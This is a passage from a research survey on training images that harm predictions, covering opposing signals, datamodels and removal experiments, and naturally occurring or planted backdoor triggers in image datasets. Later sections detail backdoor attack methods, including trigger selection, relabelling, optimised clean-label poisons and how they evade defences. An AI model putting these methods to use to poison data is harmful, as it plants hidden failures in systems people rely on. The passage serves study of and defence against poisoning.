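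Opposing signals can arise without outliers in the ordinary sense. When Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a small network to fit a smooth curve through evenly spaced points, neighbouring groups of points showed the same alternation. Whether examples act as opposing signals therefore depends on the network's internal features as well as the data.

### What the two-layer model proves

To show formally why sharpness grows, Rosenfeld and Risteski analyse a linear network with two layers:

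$$f(x,x_o)=c\,(b\cdot x+b_o\cdot x_o)$$

The first layer has weights $b$ and $b_o$, and the second is a single number $c$. The ordinary features $x$ predict the target through fixed coefficients $\beta$. The opposing signal $x_o$ is zero for most examples. In a small fraction it is large, and either positive or negative with equal probability, but the target rises by the same amount in both cases. A weight on $x_o$ that helps with the positive examples therefore hurts equally on the negative ones. If $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal, the average loss is

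$$L=\tfrac12\lVert cb-\beta\rVert^2+\tfrac12\alpha\bigl(c^2\lVert b_o\rVert^2+1\bigr)$$

The best solution ignores the signal ($b_o=0$) and fits the ordinary features ($cb=\beta$). But the curvature along $b_o$ is $\alpha c^2$, and $c$ grows as the network fits $\beta$, so the network becomes more sensitive to the signal even though it has almost stopped using it. This effect requires depth, because with only one layer $c$ would be fixed and the curvature would never change.

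They prove that, for a strong enough signal, sharpness starts between $\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, falls at first as the network discards the signal, and then climbs to at least $\tfrac58\lVert\beta\rVert\alpha$. Their assumptions put $\lVert\beta\rVert$ above 4.8, so this lower bound is more than $3\alpha$. Gradient descent with a step size above $16/(5\lVert\beta\rVert\alpha)$ would then be past the stability threshold.

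The proof covers training with infinitely small steps, which never oscillates. Rosenfeld and Risteski show the oscillation only in simulations. The model also omits partly useful signals, like sky, which their explanation depends on.

In *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved much of the missing part for a network with three weights, one strong input that is irrelevant to the answer, and one weak input that determines it. Sharpness rises above $2.37/\eta$, then falls back to about $2/\eta$, and the loss eventually approaches zero. The irrelevant input causes the spikes along the way. The proof requires particular starting weights and a limit on the size of one of them. It also uses a single irrelevant feature, whereas Rosenfeld and Risteski have two opposed groups, so it supports the general mechanism more than the claim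 about photographs.

### Checks on real networks

The toy example predicts how a network responds to sky at each stage of training. To test this, Rosenfeld and Risteski passed a plain sky-coloured image through ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10. The network's response to the colour grew quickly. Its prediction then swung between "plane" and other classes, and over time the response slowly weakened. Results were similar for blocks of other colours, a photograph of grass, and VGG-11, although VGG-11's responses weakened less.

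They also trained VGG-11 with a learning rate (the step size $\eta$) small enough to prevent oscillation, and the response to these features kept growing throughout training. With a learning rate of 0.1, the response followed the same path until the oscillation started, then declined. This is their most direct evidence that the instability itself makes a network rely less on such features.

When Rosenfeld and Risteski trained VGG-11 with batches of 128 images instead of the full dataset, the loss on the outlier groups still varied much more than on a random group of the same size. However, the groups' losses no longer alternated at every step and sometimes moved in the same direction. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, produced smoother oscillations.

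They also found opposing signals in text. In one pair for GPT-2, an early language model, a colon is followed by "the" in some passages and by a new line in others. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) proposes a related idea, that language models' progress slows during training because the gradients of different examples increasingly oppose one another, so improvements on some examples are offset by worse performance on others.

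### Whether the effect outlasts training

In a workshop abstract, Rosenfeld and Risteski say that a small number of training points can have an unusually large effect on a network's predictions, and that experiments confirm forecasts of its behaviour "during and after training". The experiments support the first claim only for predictions made during training. When a training step on sky-coloured planes raises the loss on birds, the next step largely reverses the increase. Both groups are in the training set.

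To test for natural poisoning, one would retrain the model many times without one of the groups and compare the results on test images with the same feature. Removing the planes with sky would probably help on test images of birds and hurt on test images of planes, because sky would no longer suggest "plane". The group would therefore have a real negative influence on the bird images, though any single image in it might have almost none. This influence would come from the ordinary statistics of the dataset and could occur without any oscillation.

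The evidence on test accuracy suggests that the instability is more often useful. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on datasets with misleading features. In one, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its class in 97.5% of training images but did not predict the class in the test set. Networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on colour and were more accurate on the test set. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they also relied less on backgrounds.

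Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to the minority of training images that contradict the easy rule. A large learning rate makes the network confident early, so its mistakes on those images produce very large losses, which start to dominate the total. The table above shows the same effect: doubling $a$ raises the ratio between the two groups' losses from about 17 to about 220. On this account, these images correct the model. But the experiments varied the learning rate rather than the images, and the evidence for the images' role is mainly a correlation between test accuracy and the largest share of the loss these images reached. Rosenfeld and Risteski also point out that methods which reduce oscillation sometimes improve accuracy.

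Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested more directly which images benefit. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When it reached the edge of stability, they split the run into two copies, keeping the learning rate in one and halving it in the other, which made that copy stable again. They tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the class boundary, typical images with flipped labels, and synthetic outliers made by pushing images away from the opposite class. With squared-error loss, the unstable copy learned the outliers and the images with flipped labels faster than the stable copy did, and the other two groups more slowly.

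When the researchers moved the outliers just as far but in random directions, the advantage largely disappeared, which supports the view that outliers need a shared feature and that being unusual is not enough. With cross-entropy loss, only the mislabelled images benefited, because the network soon fitted the outliers and their gradients faded. Instability may therefore help a network fit wrong labels, though this result concerns training images.

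The effect also weakened with more classes. On small ImageNet images with five or ten classes, every group did better in the stable copy. Among unaltered CIFAR-10 images, those further from their class average tended to align more with the unstable direction, but the correlation was moderate (0.39).

In a harder task, telling cats from dogs, Kwag and colleagues measured how well the network resisted small adversarial changes to 50 test images near the class boundary. The unstable copy was more resistant when the boundary images dominated the unstable direction in training, and less resistant when the researchers had pushed the synthetic outliers far enough to dominate it instead. So changing a small group of training images reversed the effect of instability on other images. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing lasting harm, but it used only one training run for each setting,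 and the outliers that reduced resistance were artificial.

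## Removing or relabelling a few training images to change one prediction

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) removed chosen CIFAR-10 training images and retrained, which Rosenfeld and Risteski had not done with their outliers. For about half of the test images they tried, removing a chosen 0.5% or less of the training set made networks misclassify the image. The removed images had helped networks classify the test image correctly. The same method also finds training images that make correct classification less likely, so it gives the nearest thing to a direct measurement of natural poisons.

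### Predicting the result of training

A datamodel is a formula that predicts how well a network will do on one particular test image, given only a list of the training images it was trained on. The quantity it predicts is the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A positive margin means the network is right. For a network trained on a subset $S'$ of the training set, the formula is

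$$\text{margin}(S')\;\approx\;\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S'}\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the weight of training image $i$ and $\theta_0$ is a constant. Every test image has its own datamodel, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 weights each.

To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recorded every network's margin on every test image. For each test image, they then chose the weights that minimise

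$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S_j}\theta_i-\text{margin}(S_j)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|$$

The first term is the average squared error over the $m$ networks. The second term penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on relatively few training images.

For example, suppose the test image is a cat, there are only five training images, and the constant is −0.2.

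| Training image | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cat 1 | +1.0 |
| Cat 2 | +0.6 |
| Cat 3 | +0.4 |
| A dog in the same pose as the test cat | −0.7 |
| Truck | 0 |

With all five images, the predicted margin is 1.1, so the network classifies the test image correctly. The dog's negative weight comes from comparing subsets. Networks trained on cat 1 and the truck have an average margin of 0.8, and adding the dog lowers it to 0.1. Removing cat 1 from the full set also leaves a margin of 0.1, so the network is still correct, but removing cats 1 and 2 lowers the margin to −0.5 and the network misclassifies the image. Removing the dog as well raises the margin to 0.2, and the network is correct again.

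Feldman and Zhang's estimator also uses random subsets, but it records only whether each network classifies an image correctly. That loses a lot of information, since more than 30% of CIFAR-10's test images were always classified correctly or always misclassified in these experiments. With 100,000 networks, the older estimator's predictions for new subsets had a correlation of 0.05 with the actual results. Using margins raised this to 0.21, and the penalised fit raised it to 0.32.

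Much of the remaining error is training noise. When Ilyas and colleagues averaged the margins of 100 networks trained on the same subset, the correlation with the datamodels' predictions was above 0.99. This correlation was computed across many test images, so it must partly reflect some images being easier than others, but the relationship also held for individual images. Nobody had a good explanation for why a sum of separate weights should describe the training of a deep network so well, and Ilyas and colleagues left the question open.

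### How few images a prediction depends on

The data support of a test image is the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify it on average, meaning that the average margin falls below zero. In the example, the data support contains two images.

Checking every possible set of training images would be impossible, so Ilyas and colleagues used the datamodels to guide the search. They picked 300 random test images, 30 from each class. For each one, they removed the ten training images with the largest positive weights, trained 20 networks on the rest, and recorded the average margin. They repeated this with 20 images removed, then 40, and so on up to 1,280, and interpolated to estimate how many removals would bring the margin to zero.

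The researchers then checked the estimates by removing the estimated number of training images and retraining. Only 67% of the test images were misclassified. Making each set 20% larger raised the figure to 92%, and they report these larger sets. The search might have missed smaller sets that also work, so for the test images that passed the check, the reported sizes are upper limits on the smallest number of removals needed.

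A fifth of the test images had an estimated data support of fewer than 40 training images, or 0.08% of the training set. For more than a quarter it was fewer than 100, and for about half it was 250 or fewer, or 0.5% (the paper's introduction gives fewer than 200, or 0.4%). The effect depends heavily on which images are removed. With the best alternative way of choosing them, it took more than 600 removals to change a fifth of the predictions, and removing up to 2,560 images with a weight of zero had almost no effect.

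Near-duplicates may account for some of the smallest sets. Ilyas and colleagues showed annotators each test image beside the training images with the largest weights. For about 10% of test images, most annotators judged that one of the training images showed the same scene.

Relabelling a training image has a stronger effect than removing it. Labelling a photograph of a cat "dog" takes away evidence for the right answer, as removal would, and also adds evidence for the wrong one. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the high-weight images but gave them the wrong label that networks had rated most likely for the test image. For half of the test images, relabelling 35 training images (0.07% of the training set) was enough to change the prediction.

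As an attack, this would be dirty-label, and the attacker would need a new set of images for every target. Both experiments are also only indirectly relevant to natural poisons, because they start from images that help. They show how much a prediction can depend on a few photographs, but not that any unaltered photograph does harm.

### Negative weights as natural poisons

A training image with a negative weight nearly meets the definition of a natural poison, because its presence lowers the margin on another image. But the weight is an average over training sets half the normal size, and a lower margin doesn't necessarily mean a wrong prediction.

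The images with the most negative weights generally look like the test image but belong to another class, as the dog does in the example. Most of them needn't be labelling mistakes. A correctly labelled photograph of a dog can make a similar-looking cat harder to classify, but a network trained without that photograph would probably do worse on other dogs.

Another experiment in *Datamodels* supports this. Ilyas and colleagues looked for the main patterns of variation among the datamodels' weights. Each pattern has one group of test images at one end and a contrasting group at the other. For three of these patterns, they removed the training images that contributed most to one end. The margin fell for test images at that end and rose for those at the other, while the average over the whole test set hardly changed. Removing training images from the opposite end had the reverse effect. Much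 natural poisoning therefore seems to be a trade-off, as with the planes and birds that share a blue sky, and deleting the harmful images would shift errors to other test images more than it would reduce them.

They also removed the 20 to 320 images with the most negative weights for each test image and retrained 20 networks each time. The margins changed much as predicted, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 across all the sets they removed, helpful and harmful. This is good evidence that groups of unaltered images lower the margin on particular test images. However, they do not report how often removing these groups corrected a wrong prediction.

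The harm from a single image is less certain. With 300,000 networks, each image is in about 150,000 of the training sets and absent from the rest, so datamodels can measure effects too small to show up in Nguyen, Seo and Oh's ten training runs. But an effect that takes so many networks to detect will rarely change a prediction. The removal tests took out at least 20 negative-weight images at a time, so they can't show how often a single image causes an error.

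The weights also depend on the size of the subsets. Small subsets better reveal the effect of a group of near-duplicates, because the whole group is absent more often. Ilyas and colleagues trained another 1.5 million networks on subsets containing 10% of the training set, and found that the datamodels for 10% and 50% sometimes pick out different training images for the same test image.

The datamodels from ResNet-9 also predicted the effect of removals on ResNet-18, though somewhat less accurately. This is better evidence that the effects recur in other architectures than the transfer of statistical patterns, because it involves actual removals. However, both are convolutional networks of the same family.

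### Deleting harmful images to improve accuracy

If some natural images lower accuracy overall, deleting them should raise it. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, tested this on transfer learning from ImageNet to a second task. They trained 7,540 networks on random halves of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and estimated how much each class raised or lowered accuracy on the second task. Removing the most harmful classes raised accuracy from 81.16% to 83.64% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.41% to 87.59% on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

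Average accuracy rose on ten of the eleven tasks, but several of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The reported figures are also somewhat optimistic because they are the best results from trying different numbers of removed classes. On Pets, keeping only a hand-picked set of relevant classes worked almost as well (87.16%), so much of the gain there may come from dropping irrelevant classes.

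They also estimated the effect of individual ImageNet images, using 71,828 more networks. The most harmful images were typically mislabelled, ambiguous or misleading. One was a photograph of a flying lawnmower, which hurt performance on a similarly shaped aeroplane in CIFAR-10. This is probably the clearest example of a single natural poison, but its effect is an estimate, and they do not report deleting only that image and retraining.

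They tested individual predictions by removing whole classes, and the results were mixed. They took 26 CIFAR-10 images that an ImageNet class appeared to harm strongly and trained 20 networks without that class. The networks classified 16 of the images correctly more often, nine less often, and one equally often. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur by chance about 23% of the time. In a larger set of 112 images, accuracy rose on 53% and fell on 34%. Deletion therefore often makes predictions worse even where the estimated harm is greatest, presumably because the network also learned something useful from the class.

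Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, deleted individual training images to improve a classifier's accuracy on the group where it was lowest. One task was to label faces as young or old, and most of the young people in the training set were women and most of the old people were men. They estimated the weights with TRAK, a method that takes less compute and uses the gradients of 100 networks, then removed the images that most reduced accuracy on the low-accuracy groups. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 56.7% to 75.6%. This took about 10,000 deletions from 50,000 images, whereas making the groups equal in size takes 30,000. Many of the most harmful images had label errors.

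This is a large gain, but 10,000 images is a fifth of the dataset, so the harm was spread across many images. The researchers had also selected the training images to create a four-to-one imbalance. Their result shows that unaltered images in a skewed dataset can do harm that is undone by removing them, but it may overstate how much harm such images do in an ordinary dataset.

The gains are smaller when the goal is accuracy on all test images. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2024) used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with crowd workers' labels, including their real mistakes, and deleted the 5% of training images with the most unusual gradients.

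| Labels | Accuracy with all images | Best accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote of three workers (9% wrong) | 90.87% | 92.21% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three workers (40% wrong) | 82.27% | 84.20% |
| CIFAR-100, crowd labels | 57.36% | 61.40% |

Other methods can achieve most of the same improvement. On CIFAR-100, for instance, a simpler filter that compares labels with the network's predictions reached 60.94%. These methods probably help only by removing wrong labels. Evidence that deleting correctly labelled photographs improves overall accuracy is much harder to find.

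### Cheaper estimates

Datamodels are hard to use in practice mainly because they require training so many networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained each one in only 17 seconds, but training 300,000 of them would still occupy one GPU for about two months, and larger networks would take far longer.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) estimates the influence of every training image on one prediction using a single training run. It gives each image an adjustable weight in the loss, then uses calculus to work backwards through every training step and find how a small change in each weight would alter the final loss on one test image. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrained, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods such as TRAK. The method required three to five times as much computation as training one network.

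The method requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to changes in the weights, which often means modifying the procedure. Its predictions become less accurate as more data is removed. The tests removed random images, whereas data support depends on removing the most influential ones together.

The method's most important limitation for studying natural poisons is that it explains one particular network, trained with fixed random numbers. Showing that an effect is reproducible therefore still requires averaging over many training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest this averaging, but it reduces the amount of computation saved. The calculation must also be repeated for each test image. For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it would take the equivalent of 30,000 to 50,000 training runs for each network, and averaging over ten networks would take at least as many runs as the original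 datamodels.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed for many test images by running the backward calculation on weighted combinations of them, then estimating the individual influences from the results. With 500 CIFAR-10 test images, the full method takes 500 backward calculations and reaches a correlation of 0.91. Their best approximation reached 0.34 with 50 calculations and 0.45 with 100, which is better than the other low-compute methods they tried but far from reliable for any one image.

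Other recent work makes rougher estimates more informative. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) adjusts how much each part of the network counts, which made TRAK more accurate on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and helped find images that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces an error to particular regions of particular training images. This could help show whether a photograph does harm because of its main subject or something else in the picture.

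## Everyday objects in image datasets that can act as triggers

A photograph labelled "motorcycle" may also show a pair of jeans, and a network can learn to associate the jeans with that label. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched for everyday objects that could serve as backdoor triggers. They looked in ImageNet and in Open Images, a set of about 1.7 million photographs labelled with every object that annotators confirmed. They found many candidates, but the objects worked as triggers only after the researchers mislabelled some of the photographs. Nobody seems to have shown convincingly that an unmodified classification dataset contains a working backdoor, although a few later results come close.

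### Searching for triggers with a graph

Objects appeal to attackers because they can be placed in front of the camera, so nobody has to edit the test image. Research on such attacks was slow because it needed photographs taken for the purpose. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, which took months to collect. Most of the pictures included one of seven objects. Wenger and colleagues wanted to find the same kind of pictures in existing datasets.

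"Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets" looks for triggers by turning a dataset into a graph. Each class of object is a node, and a line joins two classes if at least 15 images contain both, weighted by the number of such images. A good trigger appears with many other classes and often with each of them, so the paper ranks the nodes by centrality. It tries four measures of centrality, including degree, which counts a node's connections, and betweenness, which counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through it.

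The attacker next chooses which classes to poison. Suppose the trigger is jeans, which often appear with guitars, motorcycles, skateboards and helmets. Helmets also appear in many of the motorcycle and skateboard photographs. If the attacker poisoned all four classes, the network might learn to associate helmets with the attacker's target class, which would weaken the trigger and cause errors on ordinary images. Wenger and colleagues therefore look for the largest group of classes that often appear with the trigger but not with each other. In this example, the group is guitars, motorcycles and skateboards. Finding the largest group is computationally hard in general, so they run an approximate algorithm several times.

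ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so it doesn't record that the motorcycle picture contains jeans. To count co-occurrences, Wenger and colleagues used extra labels that other researchers had generated by running a recognition model on every image. They kept only labels with a confidence above 0.994. They chose this threshold using just 20 hand-labelled images, where it produced 14 wrong labels and missed 16 objects, so the ImageNet graph must contain a fair number of errors.

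A usable subset needed at least five classes, each with 200 photographs without the trigger and 50 with it. The researchers also excluded people and body parts, which would set off the backdoor by accident too often. Depending on the centrality measure, these rules left 3 to 15 triggers in ImageNet and 2 to 9 in Open Images. The lists name 25 different triggers for ImageNet, including doormats, plastic bags and wigs, and nine for Open Images. These counts are approximate. None of the lists includes the chain-link fence, which the researchers used in their main experiments. One entry is "website", which is not a physical object that an attacker could place in a scene.

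### What happens after relabelling

To plant the backdoor, Wenger and colleagues took photographs that contained the trigger and changed their labels to a target class. For example, they might relabel a photograph of a husky next to a pair of jeans as "carousel". Although the photographs are natural, the changed labels make this a dirty-label attack rather than a case of natural poisoning.

In the main experiments, a fifth of the training images had false labels. The results are averages over the three most central triggers in each dataset.

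| Training labels | Open Images: accuracy without trigger | Open Images: attack success | ImageNet: accuracy without trigger | ImageNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Changed, classes may overlap | 58% | 63% | 59% | 71% |
| Changed, classes chosen to be separate | 72% | 68% | 70% | 58% |

The attack works, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by 7 to 11 points, which a careful user would notice. Separating the classes helped on Open Images. On ImageNet, it restored accuracy but seems to have lowered the attack's success rate, though that rate varied a lot between runs. For comparison, a hand-collected dataset with a brightly coloured sticker as the trigger gave 84% success and 89% accuracy. With jeans as the trigger, all four architectures tested had success rates between 59% and 75%.

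These classification tasks were small, mostly with ten classes. When the researchers added ten unpoisoned classes, the attack success rate with jeans as the trigger was 63% on Open Images and 58% on ImageNet, even though they had removed photographs with overlapping objects. They did not test a model with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They also started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only the last three layers, so the results provide little evidence about training from scratch.

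They then tried five defences on the poisoned models.

| Defence | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Whether some small pattern pushes images into one class | Identified the target class in 16% of models |
| Activation Clustering | The network's internal response to training images | Found 9.7% of the poisons |
| Spectral Signatures | The same, with a different statistical test | Found 65.0% of the poisons |
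| STRIP | Whether predictions change when the input is disturbed | Found 4.0% of the poisons |
| SentiNet | Which part of an image most affects the prediction | Highlighted the trigger in 56.9% of images |

Even the 65% is less useful than it looks, because attack success fell by only 4% after the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained. SentiNet's figure ranged from 28% for wheels to 83% for chairs. This is a best case, because the researchers specified which images contained a trigger and which class the attacker had chosen, then judged the highlighted regions by eye.

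### Changing labels without changing images

The relabelling attack belongs to a wider group called clean-image backdoors, in which the attacker changes only labels. This could happen when a company collects its own photographs but pays somebody else to annotate them. A 2022 attack changed the labels of images that had several labels each, using combinations such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light as the trigger. The attacker had to wait for a photograph that happened to contain the combination.

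*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) extends the idea to ordinary classification with a trigger that the attacker can add. Each image gets a score

$$g(X)=\sum_{i} K\odot X^{i}$$

where $X^i$ is a small square in the bottom-right corner of colour channel $i$, $K$ is a grid of weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The weights can be random. The attacker sorts the training images by score and relabels the top 5% as the target class. At test time, slightly changing the pixels in the corner raises any image's score above the threshold.

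| Dataset and network | Success on images that already had a high score | Success on images the attacker edited |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

Chance would be about 10%. The middle column matters most because it counts test images that nobody edited. About 5% of CIFAR-10 test images should score above the threshold, and ResNet-20 put nine in ten of those from other classes into the target class. That alone would lower accuracy by roughly four points, and the loss grows as the attacker relabels more images. Training procedures that crop, flip or mask images may also disrupt the attack, because it relies on a rule about one corner of the image.

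To avoid this loss of accuracy, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, search for a feature that a network can learn from very few wrong labels. They train three networks together. A generator $G$ takes a photograph $x$ and a switch $c$, and produces a version with the feature ($c=1$) or without it ($c=0$). A discriminator rejects versions that look unlike real photographs, so the feature has to be one that already occurs in the dataset. A recogniser $Q$ guesses the setting of the switch. The total loss is

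$$L=L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda L_{\text{info}},\qquad L_{\text{info}}=-\mathbf{E}\bigl[\log Q(c\mid G(x,c))\bigr]$$

The first term keeps the images realistic, and the second makes the two versions easy to tell apart. The generator and discriminator also receive the true label, which encourages a feature unrelated to the class, such as the background colour in the researchers' illustration. $Q$ then scores the real training photographs, and the attacker relabels those with the highest scores.

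Xu and colleagues report that relabelling 0.5% of the images gave an average success rate of 92.1% across six datasets and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Earlier clean-image attacks needed to relabel 10% of the images to reach 50.9%, and they lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The search for a feature matters, since using the darkest 1% of CIFAR-10 photographs instead gave a success rate of 42.9%, compared with 100% for the full method. Without the discriminator, the success rate was 9%, because the generator learned patterns that fooled $Q$ but do not occur in real photographs.

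The method still succeeded 87% of the time on average against nine more advanced defences. Only one defence brought the success rate below 70%, to 23.9%. A standard tool for finding label errors didn't help either, because the network becomes confident about the false labels. However, these success rates are for test images that the generator has edited. The trigger occurs naturally in the training photographs, but the attacker still needs to alter the test image to use it reliably.

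### Objects as triggers with correct labels

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) describes an attack that uses no false labels. In the main example, an employee puts on sunglasses so that a face recognition system identifies him as the chief executive. The attacker slightly alters some of the executive's training photographs, which show no sunglasses and keep the correct name. The attacker optimises these alterations so that training on the photographs changes the network in much the same way as training on pictures of the employee in sunglasses labelled with the executive's name.

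For each attack, the researchers altered 26 to 30 photographs, less than 0.3% of the training set, changing each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. They compared their best variant overall with two dirty-label attacks. One used mislabelled photographs of the real object, and the other used mislabelled photographs with a digital picture of the object pasted in. In every case, the victim started from a pretrained network and retrained all its layers.

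| Trigger | Real object, wrong label | Pasted object, wrong label | Altered photograph, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.5% | 17.3% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | 100% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Tennis ball next to a cat | 73.0% | 26.6% | 75.3% |
| Phone next to a cat | 56.4% | 1.2% | 61.5% |

Using correct labels therefore makes the attack only slightly less effective here. But the success rates are probably too high, because half of the test photographs had also been used to make the poisons. Each trigger was also tested on only one pair of classes.

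The attack depends heavily on knowing the victim's architecture. Poisons made on ResNet-18 with the tennis ball as the trigger succeeded 81.5% of the time against another ResNet-18, but at most 0.4% of the time against three other architectures. Making the poisons on all four architectures at once raised success to between 37% and 94%. The victim's architecture was always among those four, so this result doesn't show how well the attack works against an unknown one.

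The researchers also tried a much simpler attack, which is more relevant to natural poisons. They added unaltered, correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the trigger. This failed completely in the 2026 experiments, but an earlier version of the study, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), reported success rates from 0% to 98.6% on a VGG16 network, depending on which two people were involved. If one person in a face dataset happened to wear sunglasses in a tenth of their pictures, those pictures could act as natural poisons, causing a model to mistake somebody else in sunglasses for that person.

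### Setting off a backdoor by accident

The attacker wants the system to be fooled only when one particular person wears one particular pair of sunglasses. Dao and colleagues took 8,104 additional photographs to see what else would fool it, and in the 2024 version they measured two ways the model could identify someone as the target by accident. In the first, someone else wears the trigger. In the second, the intended person wears a different object that resembles the trigger or covers a similar part of the face.

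| Trigger | Intended use | Wrong person, right object | Right person, wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | 98.7% | 12.5% | 50.8% |
| Sunglasses | 97.5% | 13.9% | 0.7% |

Other objects set off the beard backdoor about half the time. The researchers chose the substitute objects by judgement, and a different selection would change these percentages, but the gap between the two triggers is large enough to matter.

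They reduced the first kind of accident by adding a term to the loss when making the poisons. The term pushes predictions for other people wearing the trigger towards their own names and away from the target's. This lowered the rate to 3.9% for the beard and 2.5% for sunglasses without making the intended attack less successful. It barely changed the results for substitute objects, and an attacker can't photograph every object that someone might wear.

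Accidental activation makes a backdoor easier to notice. For example, a colleague wearing sunglasses may report that the system identified them as the chief executive. A natural backdoor would also cause harm through accidental activation, because nobody would be trying to use it. Clean-image attacks lose accuracy because ordinary test photographs that already have the chosen feature also activate the backdoor.

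### Backdoors in unmodified datasets

The experiments of Wenger and colleagues are evidence against working backdoors in the original ImageNet and Open Images labels, at least for the triggers they trained on. Before relabelling, the success rate was 0%. An exact zero is a little surprising, since these models misclassified about a fifth of ordinary images and some of those errors should have landed in the target class by chance, but there was clearly no strong effect. The team tested only a few triggers and target classes, so other combinations might have worked.

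Dao and colleagues found a stronger effect by choosing two people who seemed likely to show it. One wore black eyeglasses in most training photographs, and the other wore nothing on their face. With no added or altered images, ResNet-50 mistook the second person in sunglasses for the first person 26.2% of the time, and VGG16 did so 15.5% of the time. Adding 12 correctly labelled photographs of the first person in sunglasses raised these rates to 75.2% and 54.7%.

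To test whether the eyeglasses were responsible, the researchers added 23 sunglasses photographs, then removed the 34 pictures of the first person whose features were closest to those of the second person in sunglasses. The success rate fell from 61.5% to 6.0%, whereas removing 34 random pictures of the first person left it at 70.0%. Many of the 34 may have been the added photographs, but at least 11 were originals, and the final rate was lower than the 26.2% measured before any photographs were added. This suggests that some original photographs were acting as natural poisons.

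The researchers also suggest that part of the effect may instead occur because sunglasses hide the eyes, removing the features the network used to recognise the second person. The pair was hand-picked from a dataset of ten volunteers, and the trigger is weak, failing three times out of four.

The best candidate for a naturally occurring trigger in a widely used dataset comes from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) searched the unmodified data for outliers and found a picture of a birthday cake that appears 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset. The researchers recovered a matching trigger pattern from their own model and from one that another group had released. This is decent evidence that repeated web images can create a backdoor by accident. But these models learn to match images with captions, so the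 result may not carry over to classifiers with a fixed list of labels.

### Natural shortcuts and planted backdoors

The attacks on unaltered images support Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that planted triggers and ordinary features are hard to tell apart. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes a dataset in which every photograph taken on a cloudy day has the same label. A network would learn to predict that label from clouds whether an attacker or a careless annotator assigned it, because training uses only the images and their labels. The eyeglasses experiment also shows a gradual change from a weak natural shortcut to a strong planted one, with 12 genuine photographs accounting for most of the change.

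*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports that natural backdoors are common in clean models and as dangerous as planted ones. If so, a detector might flag a model that nobody has attacked. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that natural backdoors may cause false positives.

Other evidence suggests that natural backdoors are weaker. In *VPN* (2022), researchers searched for triggers in networks trained on ordinary MNIST digits. They found one that worked 57.3% of the time on one fully connected network and 68.2% on another, less often than triggers in deliberately poisoned models. It did not transfer to convolutional networks, so they suspect it had more to do with the model's structure than with the data. By contrast, Xu and colleagues' planted backdoors worked more than 90% of the time on both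 convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

A trigger found in a clean model may not be a learned shortcut, because a search through enough possible patterns will probably find some that make the network misclassify images, even if nothing like them occurs in the training data. To show that the training data caused a trigger, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model, as Dao and colleagues did with the eyeglasses.

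The backdoor trained with a pasted phone responded to a real phone only 1.2% of the time, and Dao and colleagues think this is because the network memorised one fixed picture. A natural shortcut has to work across photographs with different lighting, sizes and positions, so it should be much more like a backdoor planted with real objects than one planted with the same digital patch in every image.

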